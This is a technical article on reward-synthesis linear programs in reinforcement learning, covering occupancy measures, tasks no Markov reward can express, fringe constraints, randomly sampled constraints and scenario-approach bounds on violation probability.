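# Probabilistic guarantees from randomly sampled constraints in reward-synthesis linear programs

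## What is a reward-synthesis linear program, and why sample its constraints?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that follows each action. Designers usually write the rule that produces it by hand, watch what the agent does, and adjust the rule. A reward-synthesis linear program replaces this adjustment with a calculation. The designer states the task as comparisons, each requiring one behaviour to earn more than another. Each comparison becomes a linear inequality whose unknowns are the rewards, and a solver either finds rewards that satisfy every inequality or shows that none exist.

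A linear program is an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear in the unknowns. Solvers can handle very large linear programs, but only if the constraints can be written out. In reward synthesis the constraints are comparisons, and a task described in one sentence can imply more of them than there are atoms in the universe, or infinitely many. One workaround is to impose a random sample of the comparisons and then bound the probability that a further random comparison fails. The usefulness of this bound depends on what the constraints are and how many unknowns they share, so this section first explains how the program is constructed.

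### Policies, returns and occupancy measures

A Markov decision process models an agent that moves between states by choosing actions. It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a start state, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of landing in each next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy, which involves no randomness, assigns one of |A| actions to each of |S| states, so there are |A|^|S| such policies.

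A reward function R assigns a number to each state-action pair. The return of one run is the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

Discounting keeps the sum finite and makes early rewards count more. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about a third of the weight of an immediate one. Since the transitions are random, two runs of the same policy can have different returns. The value V(π) of a policy π is its expected return from the start state.

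The step that makes linear programming possible is a change of bookkeeping. Instead of following rewards through time, count visits. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of visits it makes to each state-action pair:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

At time t the expected reward is the sum, over all pairs (s, a), of the probability of being at that pair times R(s, a). Multiply by γᵗ, add up over all times, and exchange the order of the two sums. The result is

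V(π) = Σ R(s, a) · ρ(s, a) = R · ρ

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs and the dot is the ordinary product of two vectors. The value of a policy is therefore linear in the reward. It isn't linear in the policy, since a change of action in one state alters the visits everywhere downstream, but in reward synthesis the policies are given and only the reward is unknown.

The entries of ρ add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Some researchers, including Kim, Zhang and colleagues in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, multiply the entries by 1 − γ so that they add up to one. This rescales every value by the same factor, so comparisons between values don't change. The identity also holds for continuous states and actions, where the sum becomes an integral. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) base their whole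 method on it in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*.

### From a task to a program

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagined a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. They asked which tasks Alice can convey through a reward, and considered three forms her description of the task might take.

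She might name a set of acceptable policies. In the strict reading, all of them must tie for the highest value, and every other policy must have a lower value. In a looser reading, their values may differ as long as each one beats every unacceptable policy. She might instead give a partial order on policies, which ranks some pairs, ties others, and leaves the rest open. This lets her distinguish a merely useless policy from a disastrous one, which a set of acceptable policies cannot do. Or she might give a partial order on trajectories, which are state-action sequences of some fixed length N. A trajectory order can express instructions such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a subgoal within twenty.

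All three forms reduce to comparisons of return. For policies, "π₁ is better than π₂" becomes R · ρ₁ > R · ρ₂. For trajectories, no expectation is needed because the return of a fixed sequence is the discounted sum of its rewards, which is also linear in R.

Strict inequalities are awkward for a linear program, and if one weakens them to ≥, the reward that is zero everywhere satisfies them all. The remedy is a margin η, the amount by which every required comparison must hold. The program then reads:

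maximise η

subject to R · ρ(better) − R · ρ(worse) ≥ η for every strict comparison,

R · ρ(first) = R · ρ(second) for every tie,

−1 ≤ R(s, a) ≤ 1 for every state-action pair.

The bound in the last line is missing from the pseudocode that Abel and colleagues print, but the program needs one like it. Otherwise, doubling a successful reward would double the margin, and there would be no maximum. The zero reward with η = 0 always satisfies the bounded program's constraints, so the best margin is never negative. If the best margin is positive, the reward that achieves it realises the task. If it is zero, no reward function on these states and actions does.

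The computation takes time polynomial in the size of the environment and of the task description. It requires rewards that can take any value in a range. Abel and colleagues prove that if each reward must come from a finite set, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard. Nobody knows an efficient general method for NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

They also tested one of the computed rewards on a learner in a textbook four-by-three grid with a fire, a goal, and a 35% chance that a move slips sideways. Two policies counted as acceptable, both very cautious near the fire. Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, quickly found an acceptable policy under the computed reward. Under the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on a policy slightly short of acceptable. The comparison favors the computed reward, because the score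 measured closeness to the acceptable policies, which were also the program's input. It still shows that a learner can use the reward the program returns.

### Tasks that no reward can express

The answer η = 0 is not rare. The standard example has two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2. Policy 12 takes action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right, and policies 11, 21 and 22 are named the same way. The task accepts 12 and 21 and rejects 11 and 22, so the agent must use each action in exactly one state. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function.

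To see why it fails, suppose that either action carries the agent to the other state. Then the number of visits to each state does not depend on the policy. At γ = 0.9, starting on the left, the discounted count is about 5.26 visits to the left state and 4.74 to the right. The value of a policy is a left-hand term, which depends only on the action there, plus a right-hand term, which depends only on the action there. It follows that

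V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22)

whatever the rewards. If both accepted policies beat both rejected ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. Abel and colleagues show that other transition probabilities or another discount factor would not rescue the task in its strict reading. The reason is that optimality works state by state: if action 1 and action 2 are both optimal on the left, and both optimal on the right, then every combination of them is optimal.

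*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) describes the problem geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its occupancy measure, and a reward is a direction in this space. Realising the task in its looser reading means finding a flat boundary with the acceptable points on one side and the unacceptable points on the other. Such a boundary exists exactly when the convex hulls of the two groups (the smallest convex regions that contain them) do not meet. In the XOR task they do meet, because the midpoint between 12 and 21 is also the midpoint between 11 and 22. Miura's solution is to use more than one reward, each with its own threshold. In the example, we can require the discounted count of action 2 to lie between 2 and 8. Policies 12 and 21 pass with counts of 4.74 and 5.26, while 11 and 22 fail with counts of 0 and 10. The agent then has a pair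 of constraints to satisfy instead of a single quantity to maximise.

Less contrived tasks fail for the same reason. "Always move in the same direction" has no Markov reward in a grid where the state is just the agent's position. Neither does circling an obstacle either clockwise or anticlockwise, a task DeepMind (2021) used to illustrate the result, because whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the agent was already going, which the state doesn't include. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states and actions, using 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible. The share of expressible sets fell as the policies in a set became less alike.

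Later work also examines what rewards can express. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) give five axioms on preferences over histories that hold if and only if some Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, reproduces the preferences. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of stating an objective and find none that is both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise. In reward synthesis, a solver given all the constraints will detect an impossible task, but a solver given only some of them may not.

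### The fringe

For a set of acceptable policies, the obvious program has a constraint for each pair of an acceptable and an unacceptable policy, and there can be nearly |A|^|S| unacceptable policies. Abel and colleagues found a way to leave out most of the unacceptable policies. Two policies are neighbours if they differ in exactly one state, and the fringe is the set of unacceptable policies that have an acceptable neighbour. If every acceptable policy is strictly better than every fringe policy, then every acceptable policy is strictly better than every unacceptable policy.

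The proof rests on the policy-improvement theorem, a basic result about Markov decision processes. If a policy is not optimal, changing its action in some single state gives a policy that is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Repeating such changes leads to an optimal policy. The proof then considers a reward that satisfies all the fringe constraints.

Such an improving path never leaves the acceptable set if it starts from an acceptable policy. If it did, the first policy outside the set would belong to the fringe and be at least as good as the acceptable policy just before it, which the constraints forbid. The optimal policy at the end of the path is therefore acceptable.

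Any unacceptable policy can be improved in the same way until it is optimal. If this path ends at an acceptable policy, the last unacceptable policy on it lies in the fringe. That fringe policy is at least as good as the starting point and strictly worse than every acceptable policy, so the starting point is also strictly worse than every acceptable policy. The path cannot end at an unacceptable policy, because any two optimal policies can be turned into each other one state at a time without loss of value. Some optimal policy between the unacceptable one and the acceptable optimal policy would then lie in the fringe, which the constraints rule out.

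A policy has |S|(|A| − 1) neighbours, because it can switch to any of |A| − 1 other actions in any one of |S| states. If n policies are acceptable, the fringe therefore has at most |S|(|A| − 1) · n members. The published proof gives the bound as |A| · n, which omits the number of states. With four states, three actions and one acceptable policy, the fringe has 8 members, but |A| · n is 3. The theorem still holds because the corrected bound is also polynomial, but estimates of how many constraints are needed should use the corrected bound.

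In the strict reading, n − 1 equalities force the acceptable policies to tie, so the program needs to compare each fringe policy with only one of them, which can make it smaller. In the looser reading, the acceptable policies need not tie, so the program has to compare every acceptable policy with every fringe policy, which can take up to |S|(|A| − 1) · n² inequalities.

Both halves of the argument hold only if the fringe is complete. If a constraint is missing, an improving path that it would have ruled out can remain. This problem becomes more serious when the constraints are randomly sampled.

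### From a table of rewards to d features

So far the unknown has been a table with one reward for each state-action pair. That table grows with the environment, and with continuous states it is infinite. The usual remedy is to describe each state or state-action pair by a few numbers, called features, and make the reward a weighted sum of them. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give driving as an example. One feature might indicate whether the car has just hit another car, and a second might indicate whether it is in the middle lane. The weights determine how much each feature matters relative to the rest.

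Write φ(s, a) for the vector of d features and w for the vector of d weights, so that R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a). Put this into the definition of value, and w comes out of the expectation:

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = w · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = w · μ(π)

The vector μ(π) is the feature expectation of the policy, the expected discounted sum of the features it meets. It has d entries however many states there are, and it contains everything about the policy that can affect its value. The requirement that a good policy beat a bad one by the margin becomes

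w · (μ(good) − μ(bad)) ≥ η

and the program is to maximise η over w and η, subject to one such line for each comparison and to −1 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1 for each weight. That makes D = d + 1 variables. For a comparison of trajectories, the discounted sum of features along each trajectory takes the place of μ. The original table is the special case with one feature per state-action pair, equal to 1 at that pair and 0 elsewhere.

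For a fixed η, each constraint restricts the weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat surface. The acceptable weights are those that satisfy every constraint, so they form an intersection of half-spaces. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) describes the weights under which a single policy is optimal in the same way. Abbeel and Ng also maximise a margin over constraints of this form, but they bound the length of w (the square root of the sum of squares), which makes the problem a quadratic program. Limiting each weight separately keeps the program linear.

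Building the reward from features limits which policies a program can separate. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every choice of weights, so no program can separate them. In one experiment, Abbeel and Ng divide a grid into square blocks and use one feature per block. Policies that spend the same discounted time in each block are then indistinguishable, even if they behave differently within the blocks. A margin of zero may therefore mean that the task has no Markov reward, or only that the designer chose features too coarse for it. The fringe argument still applies because it holds for any reward function, including one built from features.

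Inverse reinforcement learning uses a closely related program to infer a reward from an expert's behaviour. Ng and Russell set out a linear program for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker give a current convex version, with 2·|S|·|A| inequality constraints, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025). The two kinds of program are easy to combine. For example, Kim and colleagues add human comparisons of trajectories to an inverse reinforcement learning program as further linear constraints.

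### Counting the constraints

The block experiment uses a grid of 128 by 128 cells, so it has 16,384 states, and the agent has four actions. The grid is divided into 64 blocks of 16 by 16 cells, which give 64 features. With the margin, a reward-synthesis program on this grid would have 65 variables, which is few for a linear program.

There are 4^16,384 deterministic policies, or about 10^9,864. This hardly matters if the task specifies a single acceptable policy, because the fringe then has 16,384 × 3 = 49,152 members and a solver can handle all of them. Sampling is unnecessary in that case and best avoided.

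The fringe helps only when the acceptable set is small, though, and a natural task can have an enormous one. Suppose the designer accepts every policy that turns left at one particular cell, whatever it does elsewhere. The acceptable set then has 4^16,383 members, and the fringe has three times as many. The fringe doesn't help with a partial order on policies, because each comparison in the order is a separate requirement. An order that ranks every policy needs at least one comparison for each adjacent pair in the ranking, again about 10^9,864. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the length of the task description, but that length can be exponential in the number of states.

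Comparing trajectories also produces a very large number of constraints. Actions on this grid sometimes fail and produce a random move, so away from the walls each step offers four actions and four possible next cells. Ten steps from a fixed start give 4^10 choices of action and 4^9 sequences of moves between them, or about 275 billion trajectories and close to 4 × 10^22 pairs. A reward meant to serve in several environments must also satisfy the constraints of each one. For a finite collection of environments, Abel and colleagues pool the constraints into one program. They show that this is a stricter requirement, because a task can be expressible in each of two environments even when no single reward works in both. If the environments differ in a continuous quantity, such as how slippery the floor is, the pool contains infinitely many constraints.

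Writing down the constraints also takes computation. Each constraint compares two policies and requires the feature expectations of both. On this grid, that means solving a system of 16,384 linear equations for each policy or estimating the expectations by simulation.

With continuous states, there are uncountably many constraints. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) on Ng and Russell's method state the problem as "Can't write down all constraints" and propose sampling them and using a reward that is linear in features. Both steps are needed, because a reward that is linear in features must still satisfy infinitely many constraints, and without features there would be infinitely many unknowns, only some of which a finite sample could determine. With 65 unknowns, every sampled constraint restricts the same 65-dimensional space, so it also bears on all the constraints that weren't sampled.

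Kamoutsi and colleagues study the inverse problem in continuous spaces. They restrict the unknown functions to combinations of finitely many known ones, replace the uncountable family of constraints with a finite random subset, and prove bounds on how good the resulting cost function is (a cost is a reward with its sign reversed). Each of their sampled constraints concerns a single state-action pair, whereas a constraint in the program of Abel and colleagues compares two whole policies or trajectories. The constraints in both programs are linear in a few shared unknowns, but no published work seems to extend the sampling theorems to the program of Abel and colleagues.

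## How is the sampled program built, and what does its answer show?

The procedure below is derived from two papers. It extends the constraint sampling of Kamoutsi and colleagues to the policy and trajectory comparisons of Abel and colleagues.

1. Choose d features, so that the reward is w · φ(s, a).
2. Choose what a single constraint is: a pair of policies, a pair of trajectories, or a state-action pair.
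3. Choose the sampling distribution P over constraints of that kind, and the number N of draws.
4. Draw N constraints independently from P. For each, compute Δ = μ(better) − μ(worse), the difference in feature expectations.
5. Maximise η subject to w · Δ ≥ η for the N drawn constraints, −1 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1 for every weight, and all the equalities in the task.
6. If several weight vectors reach the same η, apply a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the shortest.

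For a state-action pair, "better" means following an acceptable policy from that state, and "worse" means taking the other action once and then following the policy. Both values are linear in w, so the constraint has the same form as the others.

### Bounds and tie-breaking

The bound on the weights keeps η from growing without limit, but its size is arbitrary. Zhu and colleagues note that it can be any positive number in their inverse program. A margin of 0.2 therefore means little unless one knows the bound and the scale of the features. Rescaling a single feature can also change which reward the program selects, because multiplying a feature by ten has the same effect as letting its weight range ten times as far.

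Ng and Russell normalise the reward differently, by subtracting a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute rewards. Zhu and colleagues show that when this penalty is large enough, the best reward is zero, so setting it too high can return a zero reward even for a task that has a good one. Limiting each weight separately avoids this risk. Kamoutsi and colleagues use another normalisation to exclude constant costs, which make every policy optimal. They require a certain integral, roughly the total extra cost of all actions over the best ones, to equal 1. The margin program doesn't need this constraint as long as all runs have the same length, because a constant reward then gives every policy the same value and can't produce a positive margin.

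The probability theorems depend on the tie-breaking rule because they treat the solution as a function of the sample, and a solver that picks arbitrarily among equally good rewards doesn't define such a function. Kamoutsi and colleagues suggest taking the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. There is always exactly one, because the optimal solutions form a closed convex set, which has a single point nearest the origin. Finding it in practice takes a second optimisation, with η held at its best value. When the best margin is zero, the rule returns the zero reward.

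### Why equalities should not be sampled

In the strict reading of a task, all acceptable policies must tie, and each tie is an equality constraint. The solution often satisfies an inequality that was left out of the sample, because it only has to fall on the correct side of a boundary. To satisfy an omitted equality, it must fall exactly on the boundary, which rarely happens by chance. Most of the unsampled ties will therefore fail unless the sampled ones imply them.

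Each tie has the form w · δ = 0, where δ has d entries. At most d such vectors can be linearly independent, so even a designer with thousands of acceptable policies can impose every tie with at most d equations. If r of the ties are independent, only d − r weights remain free, and if r = d, only the zero reward is left. When the acceptable set is too large to list, the designer must either show that a short list of ties implies the rest or use the looser reading, which has no ties. Kamoutsi and colleagues similarly include their normalisation and their constraint on the expert's total cost in every sampled program, and sample only the state-action inequalities.

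### A case with two features

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) gives an example of a grid with white and shaded cells, in which all the constraints from a policy reduce to two. A version of this grid shows the effect that one more constraint can have.

The example is a grid of six cells in two rows of three. The agent starts at the top left, and the run ends at the top right. The cell between them is shaded, and the others are white. Visiting a white cell gives a reward of x and visiting the shaded cell gives y, with γ = 0.9. A move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it is. The task is to take the detour along the bottom row, so the detour must have a higher return than every other route.

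The detour visits five white cells and is worth (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656)x = 4.095x. The straight route is worth 1.81x + 0.9y. Subtracting gives the first line of the table, and the other lines are calculated the same way.

| The detour must beat | Constraint |
|---|---|
| the straight route | 2.285x − 0.9y ≥ η |
| the bottom row as far as the middle, then up through the shaded cell | 0.729x − 0.729y ≥ η |
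| the detour with one bump into the wall | −0.590x ≥ η |

At η = 0, the straight-route constraint becomes y ≤ 2.539x, one of the two constraints that Brown and Niekum report. The bump gives the other, x ≤ 0.

If the sample contains only the two routes through the shaded cell, the best solution is x = 1, y = −1, with a margin of 1.458. Both sampled comparisons hold comfortably, but the reward is useless. White cells now give positive reward, so an agent that maximises return will bump into the wall forever and collect 10, compared with about 4.1 for taking the detour.

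Adding the bump forces x below zero. The solution moves to x ≈ −0.313, y = −1, and the margin falls to about 0.185. The detour is now worth −1.28, and the straight route and the single bump are each worth −1.47. The infinitely many other routes are also each worth at least 0.185 less than the detour. In the drawing, x runs from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. Weights marked `o` satisfy the two shaded-route constraints at η = 0 but violate the bump constraint, and weights marked `#` satisfy all three.

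```
 y
 1.0   ....................o
 0.8   ..................ooo
 0.6   ................ooooo
 0.4   ..............ooooooo
 0.2   ............ooooooooo
 0.0   ..........#oooooooooo
-0.2   ..........#oooooooooo
-0.4   .........##oooooooooo
-0.6   ........###oooooooooo
-0.8   .......####oooooooooo
-1.0   .......####oooooooooo
      x = -1    0         1
```

One constraint shrinks the feasible region from 42% of the square to 5%. The probability that a sample includes it depends entirely on P. If the routes came from a walker who never takes an unnecessary step, no sample would include it.

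### Zero margin and positive margin

The sampled program is a relaxation of the full one, with the same objective and fewer constraints. Any reward that satisfies the full set also satisfies the sample, so the sampled margin can't be smaller than the full margin. In the grid, the sampled margin fell from 1.458 to 0.185 as the sample grew. Kamoutsi and colleagues saw the same effect in a program that minimises an error instead of maximising a margin. The smallest achievable error, averaged over 1,000 experiments, rose with the number of samples.

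A zero margin is therefore conclusive. If no weights satisfy the sampled comparisons with η above zero, none satisfy the full set either, so no reward built from these features realises the task. This holds for any P and N, whether or not the draws were independent. Abel and colleagues use the same property of relaxations to show that a test that compares acceptable policies only with the fringe never rejects a task that some reward can express.

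A zero margin also comes with a checkable proof. By linear programming duality, some weighted average of the sampled Δ vectors is zero or, if the task has ties, equals a combination of the tie vectors. Without ties, the average needs at most d + 1 comparisons. The XOR task, which accepts policies 12 and 21 and rejects 11 and 22, needs only two. The comparisons "12 beats 11" and "21 beats 22" have opposite Δ vectors, so no reward can satisfy both.

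A positive margin is much weaker evidence. The reward satisfies the N sampled constraints but may violate others, with a probability that the scenario approach bounds. The task may even be impossible. For example, the XOR task has four comparisons, which form two contradictory pairs. If P is uniform over the four, the chance that N draws contain neither pair in full is 4(2ᴺ − 1)/4ᴺ, which is 75% for two draws, 12% for five and 0.4% for ten. When that happens, the solver reports a positive margin for an impossible task, and the reward it returns violates at least half of the comparisons.

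A new constraint is violated, or "broken", if the better policy leads by less than η, even if it still comes out ahead. The probability that a new comparison puts the policies in the wrong order is therefore at most the violation probability, and may be much lower.

### What to sample, and from where

The designer can sample uniformly from the deterministic policies, even when there are far too many to list, by picking an action uniformly at random in each state. The designer must be able to tell which of two given policies is better, but doesn't need to write down the whole order. However, on a large grid with reliable moves and four actions, each newly entered cell has about one chance in four of sending the agent straight back, so most random policies soon get stuck in a small loop. Nearly every sampled comparison then requires only that a sensible policy beat one that loops near the start.

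On the 128-by-128 grid with one acceptable policy, the fringe is such a tiny share of all policies that a uniform sample will almost certainly miss it, and with it the harder comparisons. One could instead make P uniform over the fringe by changing the action in one random state of a random acceptable policy. That sample would be more demanding, but the proof that the fringe is sufficient still relies on including every member of it.

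When the constraints compare trajectories, P usually comes from a behaviour policy, which is whatever policy generates the runs. The designer runs it twice and says which of the two trajectories is better. Given the features, each Δ can be computed exactly with very little computation. The behaviour policy determines which mistakes can appear in the sample, as in the example of the walker who never wastes a step.

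Pairs that share a trajectory are not independent. A hundred trajectories can be paired in 4,950 ways, but at most 50 pairs can be chosen so that no two share a trajectory. A designer who uses all 4,950 pairs therefore can't set N = 4,950 in a theorem that assumes independent draws.

Sampling state-action pairs suits tasks in which the acceptable policy is already known, as in inverse reinforcement learning. Kamoutsi and colleagues draw states and actions uniformly in their experiments. For their stronger results, they require the sampling distribution P to give every small ball of states and actions a minimum probability, so that no region goes unsampled. They suggest that sampling from the expert's occupancy measure might need fewer constraints, but leave this to future work.

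States from a simulator need the same care as trajectories. Consecutive states in a run are correlated, so the designer should restart the simulator for each draw. A regular grid of states isn't a random sample, however evenly it covers the space, so the probability theorems don't apply to it unless the designer draws grid points at random.

The choice of unit also changes what the violation probability means. A value of 1% might refer to policies, pairs of runs or single decisions, and these are hard to convert into each other. For example, a policy that makes one bad decision in a hundred may still fail on most of its runs.

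### Ng and Russell's sample of states

Imposing only some of the constraints goes back to the start of inverse reinforcement learning. One of the three methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* handles a potentially infinite set of states. The expert's action must do at least as well as every other action in every state, which gives infinitely many constraints. Vaidyanath's review and Martin's lecture slides, both titled *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that Ng and Russell dealt with this by taking a large number of states and checking the condition only there. Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists this as one of two options, the other being to extend the constraints to the whole continuous space.

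Ng and Russell gave no bound on what happens in the states they left out. Their constraints were also soft. A reward built from a few features might not make the expert optimal everywhere, so they allowed violations but penalized them. An advantage of x for the expert's action counts as x when it is positive and as 2x when it is negative. This keeps the program useful when the features are poor, but a positive objective doesn't show that every sampled constraint holds, as feasibility would with hard constraints. If the expert's action has an advantage of 3 in each of two sampled states and −1 in a third, the objective is 3 + 3 − 2 = 4, even though the constraint in the third state fails.

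Another of their methods, for an expert known only through trajectories, chooses its constraints by search. It starts with the expert and one random policy, finds a reward that favours the expert, computes the best policy under that reward, and adds this policy to the comparisons before solving again. *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* sets out the full program that this search approximates, with a margin to maximise and one constraint for every alternative policy. Searching often finds a damaging constraint more efficiently than drawing at random. In the grid above, a search would have found the policy that bumps into the wall right after solving with the first two constraints. But each new constraint depends on the previous answer, so the constraints are not independent draws and the sampling theorems don't cover the result.

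### When the feature expectations are estimates

All of this assumes that Δ is exact. In a large environment it often isn't, because the designer estimates the feature expectations by averaging simulated runs. If every entry of the estimated Δ is within e of its true value, the estimated value of a comparison is off by at most d · e, because no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value. The margin is off by at most the same amount.

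Estimating the features weakens both conclusions. The sampled comparisons are certain to hold only if the estimated margin exceeds d · e. An estimated margin of zero rules out true margins above d · e, but a realisable task can have a smaller one, so the result no longer proves that the task is impossible. The estimation error affects ties most. True tie vectors may be linearly dependent, but noise makes them independent, and d noisy ties are typically enough to force every weight to zero, so ties need a tolerance.

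The number of runs can be large. With features between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, a discounted sum lies between 0 and 10. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, estimating one entry of μ to within 0.1 with 99% confidence takes about 26,500 runs. This has to be repeated for every feature of every policy in the sample, with a stricter confidence level for each one if all the estimates must be accurate at once.

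Kamoutsi and colleagues calculate how much data their program needs. They split the allowed failure probability equally between the random constraints and the estimates. The number of expert trajectories grows with 1/ε² and 1/(1 − γ)², where ε here is the error they tolerate in the recovered cost. Halving ε takes four times as many trajectories, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 takes a hundred times as many. Each sampled state-action pair also needs its own batch of simulated next states, whose size grows with the logarithm of N. In their experiments, the version with unknown transitions needed many more sampled pairs to reach the same success rate.

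Counting the simulation noise as part of the draw avoids a separate error analysis. Each constraint is then a random pair of policies together with the runs used to estimate them, and the scenario bound applies without change. However, it bounds the chance that the reward violates another noisily estimated constraint, so a designer who wants to know about the policies themselves still has to account for the estimation error.

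## What does the scenario approach guarantee about unsampled constraints?

A solver that has imposed N random comparisons returns weights w and a margin η. Suppose the designer draws one more comparison from the same sampling distribution P, with difference in feature expectations Δ. The violation probability of the solution is the chance that this new comparison fails:

V(w, η) = P{ Δ : w · Δ < η }

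*Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005), the paper that began the scenario approach, introduced this quantity for convex programs in general. If P is uniform over a finite list of comparisons, V is the fraction of those comparisons that the reward violates.

V is the probability that a comparison misses the margin, so it is also an upper bound on the probability that a comparison is reversed. A small V is informative only if η is positive, because the zero reward with η = 0 satisfies every comparison as 0 ≥ 0.

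### Two probabilities

V depends on the reward, which depends on the comparisons the designer draws, so V is random before the draw. A guarantee therefore needs two numbers. The violation level ε is the largest V the designer will accept for a new comparison. The confidence parameter β is the chance that the drawn sample leads to a reward with V above ε. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (Geng, Xie and Modarresi, 2019) describes β as the risk of drawing a "bad" set of scenarios.

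For example, suppose the six-cell grid's three comparisons are the only ones, the bump into the wall has probability 2% under P, and the two shaded routes share the rest equally. A sample of 100 omits the bump with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If it does, the reward almost certainly has V = 2%; otherwise, V is almost certainly zero. For ε = 1%, the true chance of a bad sample is therefore about 13%, even though the reward is unlikely to fail more than 2% of new comparisons.

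*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) distinguishes the same two probabilities for Markov decision processes. It bounds the risk that a policy performs below a stated level in a new environment, such as different wind conditions for a drone, and gives a separate confidence for that bound. However, it samples environments and takes the reward as given, so its theorem doesn't cover sampled reward constraints.

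### The average bound

Calafiore and Campi's first theorem concerns the average of V over all possible samples. For a program with D variables,

E[V] ≤ D / (N + 1)

The proof is short. It uses support constraints, which are sampled constraints whose removal would change the solution, and the fact that a program in D variables has at most D of them. (The next subsection proves that fact.)

Suppose we draw N + 1 comparisons instead of N. For each k from 1 to N + 1, we solve the program without comparison k and let vₖ be 1 if the solution violates comparison k and 0 if it doesn't. The solution depends only on the other N comparisons, and all N + 1 are independent draws from P, so the expected value of vₖ is E[V] for every k.

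If the solution without comparison k already satisfies comparison k, putting the comparison back doesn't change the solution, because it can only remove options and the best one remains. Comparison k is then not a support constraint of the full program. So vₖ can equal 1 only if comparison k is a support constraint of the program with all N + 1 comparisons. Whatever those comparisons are, at most D of the vₖ are 1, so their sum is at most D. The expected value of the sum is (N + 1) · E[V], and dividing by N + 1 gives E[V] ≤ D/(N + 1).

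The three comparisons in the grid illustrate the counting. The reward is x for a white cell and y for the shaded one. Each row gives the solution when one comparison is omitted.

| Comparison left out | Solution from the other two | Margin η | Detour's lead in the omitted comparison | Violated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight route | x ≈ −0.552, y = −1 | 0.326 | −0.363 | yes |
| bottom row, then up through the shaded cell | x ≈ −0.313, y = −1 | 0.185 | 0.501 | no |
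| detour with one bump | x = 1, y = −1 | 1.458 | −0.590 | yes |

Two of the three constraints are violated when left out. The program has three variables, x, y and η, so the theorem allows up to three such violations.

### Why there are at most D support constraints

In D dimensions, it takes D flat surfaces to determine a corner, just as it takes two lines in a plane. The other constraints that the corner satisfies don't help determine it. This intuition needs qualification when more than D surfaces meet at one point or when several solutions tie.

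Helly's theorem, from 1923, deals with both cases. By this theorem, if finitely many convex sets in n dimensions have no point in common, then some n + 1 or fewer of them have no point in common (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020, *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*).

Let B be the set of all points (w, η) that respect the bounds on the weights and are better than the solution. A point is better if it has a larger η, or the same η and a shorter w, because ties go to the shortest weight vector. B is convex, and no point in it satisfies all the sampled constraints, because the solution is the best point that does. By Helly's theorem, some collection of at most D + 1 sets, chosen from B and the sampled constraints, has an empty intersection. B must be in that collection, because the solution satisfies all the sampled constraints. So at most D sampled constraints are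 enough to rule out every better point. Removing any other constraint doesn't change the solution, so only these can be support constraints.

Calafiore and Campi prove the same fact by a different geometric argument. *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) lists their sampling method among the applications of Helly-type results because the method relies on a bounded number of constraints determining the answer.

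For reward programs the count is usually one lower. When the margin η is positive, the weights can be rescaled to u = w/η. Maximising η within the bounds on w is then equivalent to minimising the largest |uᵢ| subject to u · Δ ≥ 1. This program has only d unknowns and a convex objective, and Calafiore and Campi note that such an objective needs no extra variable in the count. A reward program with a positive margin therefore has at most d support constraints, as in the grid, where d = 2. All d + 1 can occur only when the margin is zero. If the designer knows that some reward built from the chosen features realises the task, the margin is positive for every sample, and d can replace D in the bounds.

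### The same argument for classifiers and finite lists

Each constraint w · Δ ≥ η requires Δ to lie on one side of a flat boundary by a margin. A linear classifier has to meet the same kind of requirement, and learning theorists have long bounded its errors by leaving out one example at a time. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, give such a bound for the hard-margin support vector machine, which finds the separating boundary with the widest margin. If each of n data points is left out in turn and the machine is trained on the rest, the average loss on the omitted points is at most (R/m)²/n, where R is the length of the longest data point and m is the width of the margin when all n points are used.

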